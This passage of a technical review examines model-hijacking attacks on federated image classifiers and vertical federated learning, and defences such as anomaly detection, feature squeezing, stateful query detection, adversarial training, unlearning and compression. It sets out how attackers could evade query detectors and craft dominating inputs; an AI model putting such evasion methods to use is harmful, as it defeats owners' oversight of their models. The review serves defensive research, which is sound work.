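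| Persistence | One poisoned round left no useful hijack after 50 more; some backdoors last over 900 rounds, but repeated poisoning is untested for hijacking | The cloaks work while the model's features stay similar, even if the client has left |
| Trace left | Altered parameters, any updates the server has stored, and later queries | Nothing in the updates or parameters, only later queries |

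## Detecting hijacking queries at the deployed model

A server cannot detect HijackFL from a client's updates, but the attacker still has to send its cloaked images to the deployed model. An owner who runs the model as an online service can examine each image before answering. Li and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. Both could reduce the attack's success to about chance, but one relies on related queries arriving together, and the other made the model unusable for ordinary users in the process.

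### Finding the one copy that stands apart

When a HijackFL attacker sends the cloaked copies of one digit, all but one should have features close to the negative anchor. The first defence, feature-based anomaly detection, looks for this pattern.

The owner doesn't know which class the attacker reserved, so it computes an anchor feature for every original class, as the attacker does. When a set of images arrives, the owner extracts their features and measures the distance from each image to each anchor. The owner treats the set as a hijacking attempt if, for at least one anchor, exactly one image is further away than a threshold. Li and colleagues set the threshold to 0.6 in all their tests. For example, the owner would flag a set of three images at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4 from the truck anchor.

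On ResNet-18, with CIFAR-10 as the original task and digits as the hijacking task, the attack's success rate fell from 92.75% to 11.64%. Across all four task pairings, on both ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, the rate ended within one percentage point of random guessing.

Li and colleagues do not explain how they scored a blocked set, so it is unclear how many sets the detector missed. If the attacker guesses whenever the owner blocks a set, 11.64% means the detector missed fewer than 1 set in 100. If a blocked set counts as a wrong answer, the detector missed about 1 in 8. The first reading seems more likely because all eight results are so close to chance.

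Either way, the owner had a large advantage in the test because it already knew which images belonged together. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could send the copies at different times, and that a real service would receive them mixed in with many ordinary images. With 1,000 stored queries, an owner would have more than 10²¹ possible groups of nine to check.

An attacker could also evade the rule by adding one ordinary photograph of a ship to the set. Two images could then lie far from the truck anchor, and the owner would no longer find exactly one. If the owner loosened the rule to allow a few distant images, more ordinary sets would match it.

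Li and colleagues did not test the defence on ordinary users' uploads, so its effect on them is unknown. They say that it has no side effects because it applies only to sets of cloaked images, but an owner who could pick out those sets would not need the defence. A dealer who uploads eight photographs of trucks and one of a car might trigger it. But the anchors come from optimised noise, so real trucks may all lie more than 0.6 away from the truck anchor and not trigger it.

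### Comparing answers before and after simplifying the image

The second defence checks each image separately. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) is based on the idea that an adversarial example often depends on fine details that the model doesn't need to classify an ordinary photograph. The owner makes a simplified copy of each image, by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels, and runs the model on both versions. If the two outputs differ by more than a threshold, the owner rejects the image.

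In tests against eleven attacks, a combination of such simplifications caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It wrongly flagged around 5% of ordinary images.

Rounding every pixel value to 0 or 255 can remove the cloak from a digit. With α = 0.5, a white pixel on the digit's stroke becomes 127.5 plus half the cloak's value, so it is at least 127.5. A black background pixel becomes half the cloak's value, so it is at most 127.5. Rounding would therefore restore the plain digit, apart from any pixels at exactly 127.5. This would not work for traffic signs, whose pixels take many values between 0 and 255, and it would badly distort ordinary colour photographs.

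Li and colleagues do not say which simplifications they used. They tried a strict threshold and a loose one, with these results on ResNet-18:

| Original and hijacking task | Utility: no defence | Strict | Loose | Attack success: no defence | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, digits | 88.03% | 57.36% | 86.41% | 92.75% | 12.23% | 89.34% |
| CIFAR-10, signs | 88.03% | 57.76% | 86.33% | 75.45% | 12.67% | 71.28% |
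| TinyImageNet-100, digits | 54.60% | 23.90% | 49.66% | 79.84% | 11.79% | 57.71% |
| TinyImageNet-100, signs | 54.60% | 24.02% | 49.66% | 67.33% | 12.06% | 55.43% |

The strict threshold stopped the attack but made the model far worse at its intended task. The loose threshold had little effect on either attack success or utility on CIFAR-10, but on TinyImageNet-100 it reduced attack success on digits by 22 percentage points and utility by 5.

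The two thresholds were far apart, at 3 and 15 for CIFAR-10 and 20 and 60 for TinyImageNet-100, so a value between them may be a better compromise. It would be hard to look for one from the published details, because it is unclear what quantity the thresholds apply to. Two lists of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in total, so it must be something else, perhaps the raw class scores.

The tests also used cloaks that the attacker had made without considering the defence. An attacker who expected feature squeezing could adjust each cloak until it worked on both the original and the simplified image. Xu and colleagues expected their method to make such an attack considerably harder but could not guarantee that it would prevent one. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that they did not consider squeezing a reliable defence on its own.

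### How many alarms would be true

A detector that catches most hijacking queries can still be of little use if those queries are rare. The strict threshold on CIFAR-10 and digits provides an example. Attack success fell by 87% of its original value, and utility fell by 35%. Assume, then, that the detector flags 87% of hijacking queries and 35% of ordinary ones, and that one query in 1,000 comes from a hijacker. (Li and colleagues measured none of these three rates, and the last is invented.) A million queries would produce:

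| | Queries | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 1,000 | 870 |
| Ordinary | 999,000 | 349,650 |

Only 870 of the 350,520 alarms, or about one in 400, would be true. In general,

share of true alarms = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of queries that come from hijackers.

The detection rate of 87% is a rough guess, because the published success rates are per digit and each digit takes nine queries. But even if the detector caught every hijacking query, only about one alarm in 350 would be true.

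The false-alarm rate matters much more, and it is also uncertain. On MobileNet-V2 with TinyImageNet-100, utility was slightly higher under the loose threshold (44.82% and 44.84%) than with no defence (44.72%). Rejecting images could not have raised accuracy if rejections counted as errors. The model's final answers may have come from the simplified images, in which case some of the lost utility was due to blurring or flattening and not to false alarms.

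At the loose threshold, the detection rate is 3.7% and the false-alarm rate is 1.8%, so by the same calculation about one alarm in 500 would be true. There would be far fewer alarms, but each would be no more informative. With the rates that Xu and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10, about one alarm in 60 would be true. For half the alarms to be true at a detection rate of 87%, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.09%.

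An owner can do much better by counting the alarms from each account instead of judging single images. At the strict threshold, 100 ordinary queries would cause about 35 alarms and 100 hijacking queries about 87. If the alarms were independent, chance would rarely move either number by more than 10, so the two kinds of account would be easy to tell apart. The owner could also record the alarms without rejecting any images, which would leave utility unchanged. However, some innocent users send unusual pictures and would set off more alarms than average. To avoid detection, hijackers could mix in ordinary photographs or divide their queries among many accounts.

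### Remembering earlier queries

Stateful detection stores a user's past queries and looks for suspicious patterns among them. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (preprint 2022, journal version 2023), Zheng and colleagues tested this approach against attackers who learn an adversarial program by querying the model. They used a detector that Chen, Carlini and Wagner had designed for adversarial examples.

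Learning a program through queries means sending nearly the same image again and again. The detector reduces each query to 256 numbers with a small network called a similarity encoder, stores them, and compares each new query with the 50 most similar ones from the same user. It raises an alarm if

(1/50) × Σ ‖G(x) − G(xⱼ)‖ < ρ

Here x is the new query, the xⱼ are the 50 nearest stored queries, G is the encoder and ρ (rho) is the threshold. Zheng and colleagues set ρ so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs arriving in random order. Real users may send many similar pictures, such as successive frames from a camera, so the rate in practice could be higher. (The article also states that raising ρ makes the detector less sensitive. By this rule, it does the opposite.)

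The attackers reprogrammed two ImageNet models, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify either skin lesions or signs of eye disease in diabetics. After each alarm, the researchers emptied the detector's memory, as if the owner had blocked the account and the attacker had opened another. The detector needs 51 queries for each alarm, so 134,400 queries allow at most 2,635 alarms. In one test with that many queries, it raised 2,266, or 86% of the maximum. The full ranges were:

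| How the attacker learned the program | Queries to the target | Alarms | Share of possible alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| By querying the target | 43,680 to 134,400 | 779 to 2,266 | 83% to 97% |
| On another model, then refined by querying the target | 4,680 to 26,400 | 73 to 461 | 68% to 89% |

Even in the best case for the attacker, it would have needed dozens of accounts.

The journal version also tests an attacker who knows about the detector and adds random noise to their queries. With a little noise, the reprogrammed models' accuracy fell from nearly 80% to about 20%, and in the longer runs the detector still raised 47% to 80% of the possible alarms. Heavy noise hid most of the queries, but the resulting programs were hardly better than random ones.

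An attacker can also fill the detector's memory with unrelated images. Zheng and colleagues estimated that this would cost about 1,000 dollars at Google's image recognition prices if the detector stored 10,000 queries per user. That may discourage someone who only wants free computing, but it would not stop someone who wants to operate under the owner's name. The experiments by Zheng and colleagues assumed unlimited memory, which no real service has.

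### Signals that remain when the attacker learns offline

The detector raised all these alarms on attackers who were still learning a program. A federated client learns its cloaks on its own copy of the model and sends no trial queries. The nearest comparison is the attacker who started on another model, but that attacker still sent thousands of queries to refine its program. The experiments also do not show whether the detector would notice someone using a finished program.

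Using HijackFL does create repetition, though. If the attacker blends the same cloak δ into two digits, x₁ and x₂, the difference between the two queries is

(αx₁ + (1 − α)δ) − (αx₂ + (1 − α)δ) = α(x₁ − x₂)

When a detector compares two queries that share a cloak, the cloak cancels out. At α = 0.5, such queries are only half as far apart in pixels as the plain digits, which already resemble each other more than most photographs do. An attacker classifying 9,000 digits would send each cloak 9,000 times. A detector that compares each query with its 50 nearest neighbours could raise its first alarm at the 51st digit, after about 450 queries, if its encoder also maps the images close together.

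The model's answers are another signal. When the attack works, the model classifies eight of the nine copies of each digit as the reserved class, "truck", so about 89% of the answers sent to the attacker's account would be "truck". The owner can count answers without storing any images, but an honest truck dealer's account would look much the same.

An attacker could weaken both signals by computing many sets of cloaks from different random starting points and rotating them, or by reserving a different original class for each cloak. Adding noise might also work better than it did against Zheng and colleagues' detector. The attacker they studied needed precise comparisons between answers to learn its program, whereas a HijackFL attacker has finished learning and only needs the model to predict the right class.

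Spreading the queries over several accounts is probably the simplest way to evade detection. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that defences with a separate record for each user assume that the owner can link queries to a person and that users hardly cooperate. A shared record for all users would avoid this problem, but the owner would have to compare each query with everyone else's, which makes false matches more likely.

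### False matches and short memories

Any detector based on similarity has to balance missed attacks against false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, illustrated this with a simplified detector. It rounds each of an image's d values to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm if all of them match those of an earlier query. An attacker adds random noise to each value and escapes if the noise changes at least one rounded value. If s is the chance that the noise on one value stays below 0.5 in size, then

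detection rate ≤ 1 − (1 − sᵈ) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

With 100 values and s = 0.9876, sᵈ is about 0.29. The detector can then catch at most 29% of the attacker's queries at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and at most 36% at a rate of 10%.

(The published theorem has (1 − s)ᵈ in place of 1 − sᵈ. That is the chance that the noise moves every value too far, but moving one is enough. The printed bound is still true but is much weaker when d is large.)

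Their experiments with two existing detectors, on random samples of up to a million images, showed the same trade-off at every threshold, and it worsened as the attacker's queries grew less alike. This matters for the nine copies of one digit, which differ by half the difference between their cloaks. That difference can be large, and an owner who loosens the threshold enough to link the copies will also link more ordinary photographs.

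*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) examined three recent detectors whose developers had reported that a leading attack never succeeded against them. All three proved vulnerable to other attacks. Each also stores a limited history that the owner has to clear from time to time, so an attacker can stop after an alarm and start again later. The developers had not tested whether the detectors would withstand such repeated attempts.

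Ali and colleagues used traffic signs to measure one detector's false-alarm rate, which its developers had not reported. The detector wrongly matched 99.5% of images of 80 km/h signs to other kinds of sign, and 72.6% under a stricter definition of similarity. For stop signs, which look more distinctive, the stricter definition reduced the rate from 16.4% to 0.5%. A service that reads speed limits could hardly use this detector, even if it worked well on varied photographs.

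Ali and colleagues also found that randomly cropping images before classification made one of the detectors considerably harder to defeat, so stateful detection may still be useful alongside other defences. But they note that the developers of stateful detection did not design it for attacks prepared entirely on another model, and that how well it works against them is still unknown. HijackFL is such an attack, although it needs repeated queries to work.

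### Checking whether an image is ordinary

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input resembles the data a model learned from. The owner can apply it to a single image, so spreading queries over time or between accounts does not help an attacker. Li and colleagues did not test this defence, and no one else appears to have, though cloaked digits seem easy to detect this way because they can differ visibly from ordinary photographs.

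A detector's success would probably depend on which information it uses. A simple detector treats an image as unfamiliar if the model is unsure of its class. HijackFL aims for features that make the model more than 99% certain, so successful cloaks should often pass this check.

A detector could instead compare an image's features with those of ordinary photographs. The overlap in Li and colleagues' feature plot suggests this would be difficult, but a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that exist among hundreds of features. The attacker also pulls all the images of a class towards a single anchor, so cloaked images might be recognisable because they vary less than real photographs of trucks do.

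Inspecting the image looks more promising, because HijackFL does not limit how strange a cloaked digit can look. The owner could check the pixels with a separate network that is never shared with the clients. An attacker would then have to evade a detector it could not study directly. Making the cloaked images look more like photographs might help the attacker, but would probably make the attack less accurate.

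*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* notes that adversarial examples have proved difficult to detect by judging each query on its own, and cites a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. That evidence is old and concerns much smaller image changes than a cloak makes. It is a good reason to expect attackers to adapt, but it doesn't show that HijackFL's current cloaks would evade detection.

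Federated learning makes unusual images harder to detect because the owner needs examples of ordinary ones for comparison, but the training data stayed with the clients. The clients could train a detector together, as they trained the model, but the attacker would then receive a copy of the detector. The owner could instead use public images or data from trusted customers, but these may differ from what most users send.

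Here too, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. People upload screenshots, drawings and blurred photographs to image classifiers for innocent reasons, and a detector may flag some of them. If one query in 1,000 came from a hijacker, and a detector caught every hijacking query but also flagged 1% of ordinary images, ten out of eleven alarms would still be false.

This kind of detector would also miss some parameter-free hijacks. In the attack by Ghorbel and colleagues, someone who uses an emotion-recognition model to identify people sends it unaltered photographs of faces, which are the inputs the model's owner expects.

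### Models that run on users' devices

Every defence in this section works only if the owner receives the queries. Many federated models, such as phone keyboard models, run on the clients' own devices. An attacker can classify its cloaked images on its own copy of such a model and at its own expense, so the owner has no queries to inspect and no account to block. An investigator would also have no online service to trace back to the owner, though someone might still recognise the model inside the attacker's software.

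The owner could build a detector into the app. Xu and colleagues suggest that a classifier running locally could warn the user or switch to a safe mode, such as returning a drone to its base. This makes sense when an outsider is trying to deceive the user's device, but a hijacker is the user and can ignore the warning or, with enough control over the device, remove the detector.

The app could report its alarms to the owner instead, but that would send out information about inputs that federated learning was supposed to keep private. If hijackers were rare, most of the reports would be about innocent people.

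## Training a model that is harder to hijack

Detectors help only an owner who receives the queries. A defence built into the model's parameters would stay with the model even on a client's phone. Researchers have developed several training methods that might help, but they tested them on adversarial examples or on other kinds of hijacking. Li and colleagues tested only defences that inspect queries, so we can only infer how these training methods would affect HijackFL.

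### Adversarial training by the clients

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. Kim and colleagues write its objective as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ (theta) is the model's parameters, x is a training image, y is its correct class, and L is the loss. δ is the change to the image, and S is the set of changes the defender considers. The inner part searches for the most damaging change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the parameters so that this change does little harm.

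Suppose a model gives a photograph of a truck a probability of 0.90 for the label "truck", which gives a loss of about 0.11. If the worst permitted change cuts the probability to 0.20, the loss rises to 1.61. Adversarial training adjusts the model to reduce this higher loss, instead of the 0.11 used in ordinary training.

In federated adversarial training, which Zizzo and colleagues introduced in 2020, each client makes the adversarial examples on its own local model. It trains on them along with ordinary data, and the server averages the updates as usual. Kim and colleagues had 40 clients alter half of their images in this way, using ten small steps to search for each change. The accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

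| Training | Ordinary images | Insider's attack | Outsider's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Federated adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| pFedDef | 66% | 48% | 62% |
| Adversarial training, each client alone | 30% | 28% | 28% |

Federated adversarial training was much better at stopping outsiders than insiders. On fake news detection, it left the victims with 61% accuracy against outsiders and 0% against insiders. A HijackFL attacker is an insider because it receives the hardened model and can use it to compute its cloaks.

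The method also made the model 13 percentage points less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and it takes a lot of computing. Each step in the search for an adversarial example takes about as much work as an ordinary training step on the same image. A client that made new adversarial examples for half its images on every pass through the data, with ten steps each, would do about six times the work of ordinary training. Clients can reduce the work by reusing the examples for several rounds. In tests of pFedDef, Kim and colleagues also found little benefit from altering more than 30% of the data or taking more than five steps. At 30% and five steps, the work would be about two and a half times that of ordinary training.

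### Giving clients different models

Kim and colleagues designed pFedDef to make a client's own model less useful for attacking others. It combines adversarial training with FedEM, in which each client has its own mixture of several shared models. With three shared models, the output of client c is

h_c(x) = π₁h₁(x) + π₂h₂(x) + π₃h₃(x)

Each h is the output of one shared model, and the weights π add up to 1. Each client learns its weights from its own data.

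Suppose the three models give an attacker's image probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 for "ship". A client that weights the models 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives the image a combined probability of 0.71, but a client that weights them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 gives it 0.29. The attack may therefore work on the first client and fail on the second.

Adversarial training increased the differences between clients. Kim and colleagues measured the distance between clients' decision boundaries in the directions that adversarial examples follow. The average was 4.48 for FedEM and 32.7 for pFedDef, which uses adversarial training.

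pFedDef also lets stronger devices do some of the work of weaker ones. Suppose four clients hold equal amounts of similar data, and the server wants 30% of all training images to be adversarial. If two clients are too slow to make any, the other two can each alter 60% of theirs. In tests, this sharing helped most when few clients had computing power to spare.

Against insiders on CIFAR-10, pFedDef reached 48% accuracy, compared with 30% for federated adversarial training, a relative improvement of 60%. But it did worse on ordinary images and against outsiders. Kim and colleagues also found that federated adversarial training became about as robust as pFedDef when clients trained the finished model further on their own data, which is a simpler way to make clients' models differ. pFedDef also trains and sends three models instead of one, which takes roughly three times as much computation and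 communication.

HijackFL attacks a single deployed model, whereas pFedDef protects clients who each use their own model. An owner running one online service could choose a mixture of the shared models and keep the mixture weights secret. However, the server sends all three shared models to the clients, so an attacker would lack only those weights. If the attacker found a cloak that made each shared model give "ship" a probability of at least 80%, every possible mixture would also give it at least 80%, because a weighted average cannot be lower than the smallest value being averaged.

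Such a cloak might be hard to find. When several attackers combined the changes they had computed on different clients' models, they did more damage to FedEM but hardly any more to pFedDef. These were small changes meant to cause any mistake rather than a specific one, so the result does not show how cloaks would affect pFedDef.

### Weakening parts of the image

Xiong and colleagues combined adversarial training with a filter that changes each image before the model classifies it. The filter uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns:

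x = UΣVᵀ

U and V describe the patterns, and Σ (sigma) holds their strengths, called singular values. For example, a 2 by 2 image with rows (150, 50) and (50, 150) is the sum of an even grey of 100 and a checkerboard with rows (50, −50) and (−50, 50). Their singular values are 200 and 100.

The filter multiplies each singular value by a number from a mask that the client learns during training. If the mask leaves the grey alone and halves the checkerboard, the image becomes (125, 75) and (75, 125). Xiong and colleagues hope that the mask will learn to weaken the patterns that adversarial examples exploit and keep the ones that identify the object. (They define the mask as a full grid, but only its diagonal matters because Σ is zero elsewhere. For a 32 by 32 image, that leaves 32 useful numbers out of 1,024 in each colour channel.)

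Each client trains its model and mask together, giving equal weight to the loss on ordinary and adversarial images. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, with 10 or 100 clients and 400 rounds. The attacker made adversarial examples on its own model with four different methods, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. For the larger of the two networks, WideResNet-28-10, the accuracies, averaged over the four attacks where there was one, were:

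| Data | Ordinary images: adversarial training | Ordinary images: with filter | Under attack: adversarial training | Under attack: with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, evenly divided | 86.0% | 86.4% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10, unevenly divided | 74.5% | 77.5% | 47.0% | 56.0% |
| SVHN, evenly divided | 95.7% | 95.5% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| SVHN, unevenly divided | 90.8% | 92.0% | 24.0% | 26.2% |

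The filter consistently outperformed federated adversarial training, though usually by a small margin. With the smaller network, VGG11, it added about 2 to 5 points. Uneven data did far more harm than the filter could offset, and even when the SVHN data was divided evenly, the centrally trained model used for comparison reached 88.7% under attack.

Xiong and colleagues criticise adversarial training for requiring too much computation and call their own method efficient, but they report no running times. Their method includes adversarial training and also decomposes every image, so it is hard to see how it could require less computation.

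It is also unclear which mask an owner would deploy, because in the published algorithm the clients send their masks back to the server, but the server combines only the parameters. If the clients never saw the deployed mask, an attacker would have to compute cloaks without knowing exactly how the model would filter them, but if they received it, the attacker could include it in the search. Because a cloak makes up half of the blended image, the attacker could also put its pattern into the strongest singular values, which the filter may have to keep for ordinary photographs.

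### What happens to one pixel

Whether a defence against small changes would stop a cloak depends partly on how large the cloak's changes are. Blending a pixel of value x with a cloak pixel of value δ changes it by

(1 − α)(δ − x)

where α is the weight of the attacker's image. For a black background pixel in a digit image, x is 0, and with an equal blend the results are:

| Change | New value | Size of the change |
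|---|---|---|
| Largest adversarial change in the tests by Xiong and colleagues | 8 | 8 |
| Equal blend with a cloak value of 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal blend with a cloak value of 255 | 127.5 | 127.5 |

Even at α = 0.7, the top of the range in which HijackFL worked best, a pixel can change by up to 76.5, more than nine times the usual limit of 8. To keep every possible cloak within that limit, the attacker would have to give its own image about 97% of the weight.

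(Kim and colleagues set a different kind of limit, 4.5 on the straight-line size of the whole change. If colour values run from 0 to 1, spreading this evenly over a CIFAR-10 image would change each value by about 21 on the 255-point scale.)

The owner could train the model on photographs blended with strong patterns at equal weight, which might teach it to ignore a cloak on a photograph. Blending would be more sensible than repeating adversarial training with a limit of 127.5, because it would keep half of the photograph's contrast. A change of up to 127.5 can turn any photograph into a uniform grey, and no model could then tell a truck from a frog.

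The image under a cloak comes from outside the original task. Adversarial training teaches the model to classify a slightly altered truck as a truck, but not how to handle a handwritten 3, which belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The owner could add unrelated images to the training data and train the model to give every class the same probability for them. These images would have to be varied enough to cover tasks the owner had not thought of.

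Elsayed and colleagues ran the closest direct test. Their reprogramming attack worked almost as well on an ImageNet network with adversarial training as on the same design without it. They suggest three reasons: the attacker wants the network to do a new task, not make a particular mistake; the program can be much larger than an ordinary adversarial change; and a defence learned on one kind of data may not work on another. All three apply to HijackFL. However, their program had far more pixels than a cloak for a 32 by 32 image, and they tested a single, centrally trained network.

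Adversarial training could still make cloaks less effective by making the model less sensitive to its input. In the linear estimate by Zheng and colleagues, the effect of a program is its permitted size per pixel multiplied by the sum of the average gradients, which lower sensitivity would reduce. But an equal blend allows changes about 16 times as large, so even if training reduced the gradients to a quarter, the attacker would still get four times the original effect. The estimate is unreliable for such large changes, so measuring the protection would require testing cloaks on a hardened federated model.

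### Unlearning a named task

Ghorbel and colleagues designed two defences specifically against hijacking. The first, meta-unlearning, trains the model on its original task while making it worse at one unwanted task. It is meant to alternate between two steps:

θ′ = θ − a × gradient of L_original

new θ = θ′ + b × gradient of L_unwanted

The first step reduces the loss on the original task, such as recognising emotions. The second increases the loss on the unwanted task, such as identifying people. Ghorbel and colleagues set a to 1 and b to 0.01, since stronger unlearning did too much damage to the original task. (The published algorithm applies the second step to the old θ, which would discard the first step. The description and the results suggest that this is a slip.)

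They tested the defence against two attackers. One used SnatchML, their method of comparing the model's scores for a new image with its scores for reference images. The other had enough labelled data to train a neural network for the hijacking task. For a model trained on emotions and hijacked to identify people, the accuracies before and after unlearning were:

| Network | Emotions | Trained attacker | SnatchML |
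|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 94% → 67% | 84% → 12% | 29% → 33% |
| ResNet-9 | 95% → 62% | 41% → 11% | 21% → 27% |
| MobileNet | 93% → 77% | 65% → 50% | 24% → 23% |

Unlearning sharply reduced the trained attacker's success on two of the networks but hardly affected SnatchML. The results were similar when Ghorbel and colleagues used a gender model to infer ethnicity and a pneumonia model to infer the type of infection. Across the three pairs of tasks and three networks, SnatchML was more accurate after unlearning in six of the nine cases, and accuracy on the original task fell in eight.

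The defence did limit what the best available attack could achieve. For the small network, an attacker with enough data could identify 84% of people before unlearning. Afterwards, the better attack was SnatchML, which identified 33%. But the defence also reduced the model's accuracy on emotions by more than a quarter.

One possible reason for the poor result against SnatchML is that a model can have a high loss and still retain the information. A model that always called Anna "Ben" and Ben "Anna" would have a very high loss on identifying them, but its outputs for the two would still differ, and SnatchML needs only that difference.

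The owner also has to specify the unwanted task in advance and supply labelled examples of it. A HijackFL attacker can choose any task, and the owner of a photograph classifier has no reason to expect digit recognition. Related tasks are hard to separate even when the owner knows about them, because the features that show a smile may also help identify a face.

In federated training, clients would also have to label their images by identity for the model to unlearn identities, which would create the kind of sensitive record that the owner wants to avoid. A phone that holds only its owner's portraits could not compute a useful unlearning step alone, because it has no images of anyone else for comparison. Ghorbel and colleagues did not test meta-unlearning in federated training or against an attacker who uses the model's features, which a client can read from its own copy of the model.

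### Making the model smaller

The second defence by Ghorbel and colleagues does not require the owner to name the unwanted task. Because they suspected that spare parameters make a model easier to hijack, they looked for a small model that still performed well. The quantity to minimise was

a × L_original + b × number of parameters

where a and b set the balance between accuracy and size. They tried 14 widths between 0.1 and 0.75 of the original, using the same factor for every layer, and chose the best compromise with a standard ranking method. For ResNet-9, the chosen width was 0.1 in every test. SnatchML's accuracy before and after compression was:

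| Hijacking task | With scores | With features | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying people in CK+ | 25.7% → 21.7% | 29.3% → 29.4% | 1.1% |
| Identifying people in Olivetti | 23.2% → 14.4% | 47.9% → 35.9% | 2.5% |
| Viral or bacterial pneumonia | 76.4% → 54.1% | 78.7% → 75.6% | 50% |

(The article reverses the relative reductions for scores. It gives 29% for Olivetti and 38% for pneumonia, but these figures show 38% for Olivetti and 29% for pneumonia.)

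Compression lowered accuracy on the original task by only 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points across all the networks. The compressed model also takes less computation to run and less data to send. At a tenth of the width, most layers have about a hundredth of their parameters, which would be an advantage in federated learning. Finding the right width takes more computation, because a federation might have to repeat its training for each of the 14 candidates. The owner could choose the width using public data instead, if suitable data existed.

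However, the protection was uneven. In the pneumonia test, compression cut the accuracy of the attack through scores almost to the level of guessing but barely reduced the accuracy of the attack through features. That would help an owner whose customers see only scores, but a federated client with a readable copy of the model can use the features. The other two networks generally changed less, and the small network became slightly easier to hijack through its pneumonia scores. Ghorbel and colleagues think the original and unwanted tasks sometimes rely on the same fine details, so the compressed model keeps the details that both need.

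Smaller models may resist HijackFL better, since the attack worked less well on MobileNet-V2, a compact design, than on ResNet-18. But the two designs differ in many other ways. Englert and Lazić's proof about reprogramming random networks also offers little support for compression, because it requires a network to have no more units than inputs, and a narrower network meets that condition more easily.

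A defence that removes only what a model has learned may still leave enough for a hijacker to use. Ghorbel and colleagues applied SnatchML to a small, untrained network with random parameters, and its features were enough to identify 80% of MNIST digits correctly.

### Resisting every other task

An owner who cannot predict the hijacking task would want a model that works only for its original task. Englert and Lazić proved that very long training can make reprogramming fail, which suggests that this is possible for a fixed model, but their proof covers only two-layer networks under special conditions. Elsayed and colleagues tried to reprogram trained ImageNet networks to read digits and succeeded with every one, so ordinary training is evidently not enough to prevent reprogramming.

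Resistance to fine-tuning is a different property from resistance to parameter-free hijacking. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on data for a new task. Ghorbel and colleagues describe a related approach, in which Song and Shmatikov trained a new classifier on one of a model's existing layers to predict sensitive attributes. A defence that made this extra training slow or unsuccessful would hinder an attacker who changes the model or adds to it, but a HijackFL attacker does neither. In the unlearning results, the same defence reduced a trained attacker's success from 84% to 12% but slightly increased SnatchML's accuracy. A test that covers only fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about parameter-free hijacking.

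Resistance to further training would also be awkward in a federation, because clients have to train the model in every round. The server could add the resistance after the last round, but attackers could still fine-tune the copies they received earlier. Honest clients might object as well, since many join to get a model they can adapt to their own data.

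## Hijacking the joint prediction in vertical federated learning

A HijackFL client can leave the federation and keep using what it learned from its copy of the model. In vertical federated learning, no party has a complete copy to take, but every party must contribute to every prediction, and a dishonest party can use its contribution to determine the result. This lets it control the model's original task, such as approving loans, but not add a second task.

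### How a party keeps its influence

Suppose a bank and a financial-technology firm score loan applicants together. The bank knows people's incomes and which past borrowers repaid, and the firm knows how people spend. Each party's part of the model, called a bottom model, turns that party's features into an embedding, a short list of numbers that it sends to the top model.

During training, the bank compares the prediction with the correct label and sends the firm a gradient, which shows how a change in the firm's embedding would affect the loss. The firm uses it to adjust its bottom model. After training, the bank sends the ID of each new applicant and the firm replies with an embedding. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a service in which the bank pays for each prediction but cannot check that the firm used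 the agreed data and model.

Real embeddings have ten or more numbers, but one number each is enough to see the problem. Let the top model add the two numbers and convert the sum z into a probability of approval, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). (The numbers are invented.)

| | Bank's embedding | Firm's embedding | Sum | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Firm cheats | −2 | 6 | 4 | 98% |
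| Firm cheats, worse applicant | −4 | 6 | 2 | 88% |

If the bank's number never falls below −4, the firm can get any applicant approved by sending 6. The top model works correctly in all three rows.

### One input that outweighs every other

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, call an input with this effect an adversarial dominating input. They define it as one that keeps the variance of the model's output below a small limit across the other parties' inputs. In their experiments, they counted an input as dominating if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for at least 95% of the other party's test records. An ordinary adversarial example is weaker because the firm would craft it against one applicant's bank record, and it would usually fail against another's.

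Some federations pay each party according to how much its data contributed to a prediction. A dominating input makes the other party's contribution look negligible, so the attacker can also collect most of the payment.

The attacker sees the joint predictions but not the bank's model or data. It recruits a few customers who submit records to the bank and reveal them to the attacker. Twenty were enough for handwritten digits. The attacker then adjusts its own input, going through these records one by one, to reduce

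a × (loss on the chosen answer) + b × (sensitivity of the output to the bank's input)

where a and b are weights. It estimates the necessary gradients by comparing the model's outputs on slightly different records. In the stealthier version, each feature may move only within a range based on its normal variance.

Pang and colleagues divided each of six datasets between two parties. The success rate is the share of the attacker's test inputs that it could turn into dominating ones. For the stealthier version, the rates were:

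| Dataset | Unaltered inputs that already dominate | Random inputs | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE, photographs and text | 0% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Credit, loan defaults | 25.0% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
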